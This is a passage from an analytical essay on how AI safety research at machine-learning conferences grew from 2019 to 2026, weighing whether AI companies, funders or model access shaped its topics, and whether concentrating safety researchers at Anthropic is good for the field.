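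The compilers also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found at least one link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose texts they could retrieve. The rest of the 2026 papers came mostly from people with no visible link to organisations usually counted as part of the safety field.

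That seriously weakens the strongest version of the hiring explanation, because the companies can't have assigned topics to hundreds of authors they neither employed nor mentored. They could still have influenced those authors. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Anthropic can choose an interpretability project without ever contacting the company, and may use methods or tools its staff published.

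The figures also understate the companies' part in safety research as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of their work on their own websites, which the project didn't cover. The project also looked for a fixed list of affiliations, and only on each paper's first page and at the start of its acknowledgements, so it missed some connections.

Authors credited Open Philanthropy as a funder in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy supported more of these papers than any one of the three companies co-wrote, so funders' preferences are at least as plausible an influence on the research agenda as the companies' preferences.

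#### Comparing the topics

The mix of topics at the conferences resembles the mix in the 80 company papers from 2022 to 2024. The next table combines some categories to make the two lists more comparable.

| Topic | Company papers, January 2022–July 2024 | Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Training and supervising models with human judgment | 39% | 27% |
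| Robustness, red teaming and dangerous-capability tests | 24% | 27% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |
| Agent foundations | at most 2.5% | 1% |

The match is approximate. The company list has no separate entry for agent foundations, so 2.5% is the share for all of "safety by design". In the conference data, the second row combines alignment training with scalable oversight, and the classifier labeled some work on explaining models as non-safety research. The company figure for interpretability averages Anthropic, which did a lot of it, with two companies that did much less.

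The two sets differ even more in the years they cover. Three-quarters of the conference safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, after the company count ended. A fairer comparison would use the same years and have one person or model sort both sets.

Even a perfect match between company and university research topics wouldn't reveal the cause. Their topics would become similar if universities copied the companies, but also if powerful language models made interpretability experiments much easier and both groups independently did more of them. Agent foundations would be rare in either case. It is probably even rarer here than in the field as a whole, because conferences that favour experiments aren't a natural place to publish it.

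The topics on which the two groups differ are more useful. Anthropic has made model organisms a routine tool and published several studies on control, but the conferences accepted only 5 papers on model organisms and 9 on control in eight years. If outside researchers quickly copied the companies, there should be more of these papers. The classifier may have put other papers on these topics under deception or interpretability, and some may still be in peer review, so the low counts are modest evidence against strong company influence. They might also mean outsiders copy only what they can afford or get permission to do.

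### What the dates could show

The number of safety papers grew fastest just after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

| Conference year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Researchers usually submit papers several months before a conference, so they wrote most of the 2024 papers in 2023 and early 2024. That timing fits both the idea that language models attracted everyone at once and the hiring explanation, because company safety teams were growing in the same period. Google DeepMind's team grew by 39% in 2023.

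Anthropic's fellowship may have reinforced the trend but can't have started it. Anthropic planned to match its first fellows with mentors in March 2025, after the 2024 jump, and interpretability had been ahead of adversarial robustness, previously the largest topic, since 2023. MATS is older and could have played some part, although its early cohorts were too small to account for hundreds of papers.

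Dated job histories could help separate these explanations by showing whether researchers changed subject before or after joining a company. If most had already moved to language models, as Christiano had, the companies were selecting people who agreed with them. If people tended to change subject in their first year on the job, or shortly before applying, that would suggest the employers influenced the change.

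The release dates of models would help too. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run experiments they couldn't before. If people without company ties publish more interpretability papers after such releases, but hardly more after new job openings, access to models is the better explanation. Researchers could use grant dates to test the funders' influence in the same way.

It would also be useful to look at whether outside research on a topic declines after a company stops working on it. Google DeepMind's shift away from sparse autoencoders is a poor test, because the team published its reasons and outsiders may have found them convincing. A team that closes because of a quarrel or a budget cut would be a better test, since the value of its research hasn't changed. If outside work on its topic also declined, researchers had probably been choosing the topic because of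 the jobs available.

MATS may already have the best data for measuring the effect of mentoring. Its mentors rank their applicants, make offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last applicant to get an offer and the first to miss out are probably similar. If researchers followed many such pairs for three years and found that the fellows stayed with their mentors' topics while the others moved to different ones, mentoring would be the likely reason. No such study appears to have been published, and it would need several cohorts because each mentor takes only one or two people.

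### Is the concentration good for the field?

Even if the companies didn't cause the shift to language models, having so many safety researchers inside them affects what the field can do. *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic alone now employs most of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill, though nobody has measured this. Anthropic has 40 of the 620 full-time equivalents on the September 2025 list, so it would have a majority only if each of its researchers counted for more than 14 people elsewhere. The figure of 40 is probably too low and is certainly out of date, but the claim still requires weighting Anthropic's researchers very heavily. A commenter on the essay also called it an exaggeration to say that the safety community barely exists outside Anthropic.

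Researchers at a company can study behaviour that doesn't occur in smaller models. Another commenter on the essay thought this was true of most interesting or worrying behaviour, and added that outsiders who find something can't be sure it is new, because companies publish late or not at all. People inside can also get their work used. One of Anthropic's early fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and it became a key part of the safeguards on the company's more dangerous models. A university researcher could have had the same idea but would have needed someone at Anthropic to adopt it.

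Some of the benefit reaches outsiders. Other fellows released software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, and anyone can use it on the models it supports. In the debate under Ngo's earlier essay, a defender of the companies argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says he expected to learn a great deal from direct contact with the development of leading models, and saw some advantage in having many colleagues with the same concerns. But he accepted that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent. He worried about groupthink, about people becoming less willing to criticise the company, and about the field depending too much on one organisation. He decided that his particular job was worth taking even though it would add to the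 concentration.

Mark Xu argues more narrowly in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that Google DeepMind may well build the most capable models because it has a lot of talent and owns its computers, whereas Anthropic rents computing power from companies that could become competitors. Yet the average safety researcher will probably find Anthropic more pleasant to work at because more colleagues there care about safety. If Xu is right, researchers' preferences could leave too few safety researchers working on the most important models, without any employer intending it.

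Relying on similar research is risky because the projects can all fail for the same reason. Suppose three approaches each have a 20% chance of solving some problem. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%. Concentration could still be worthwhile if putting everyone on one approach raised its chance of success above 49%. Research that needs very large models may work that way.

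The three companies' approaches differ somewhat. OpenAI, for example, relies more on models' written reasoning, and Anthropic more on model organisms. But all three assume that people can learn to align much more capable systems by experimenting on today's. If that assumption is wrong, all three research programmes could fail.

An employer can also end a line of work, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. The nonprofit MIRI has done the same, but the consequences for the researchers are different. Demski went back to thinking about his research problems while still looking for funding. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, they lost access to the unreleased models they had been studying.

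Other employers could reduce this dependence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, received commitments for that amount in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay about the dangers of concentrated funding, notes that governments and foundations beyond the usual funders have also begun to pay for safety work. Most of these employers will still need the companies' permission to study their newest models.

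Agent foundations research would be a cheaper way to spread the risk. Anthropic spends about $15,000 a month on computing power for each fellow, or $60,000 over a fellowship, and a theorist would need very little of that. Finding the people might be harder. The MATS interviews suggest that Connectors need years of reading and argument before they produce much, and someone deciding whether to spend those years on theory can see that few jobs await them afterward.
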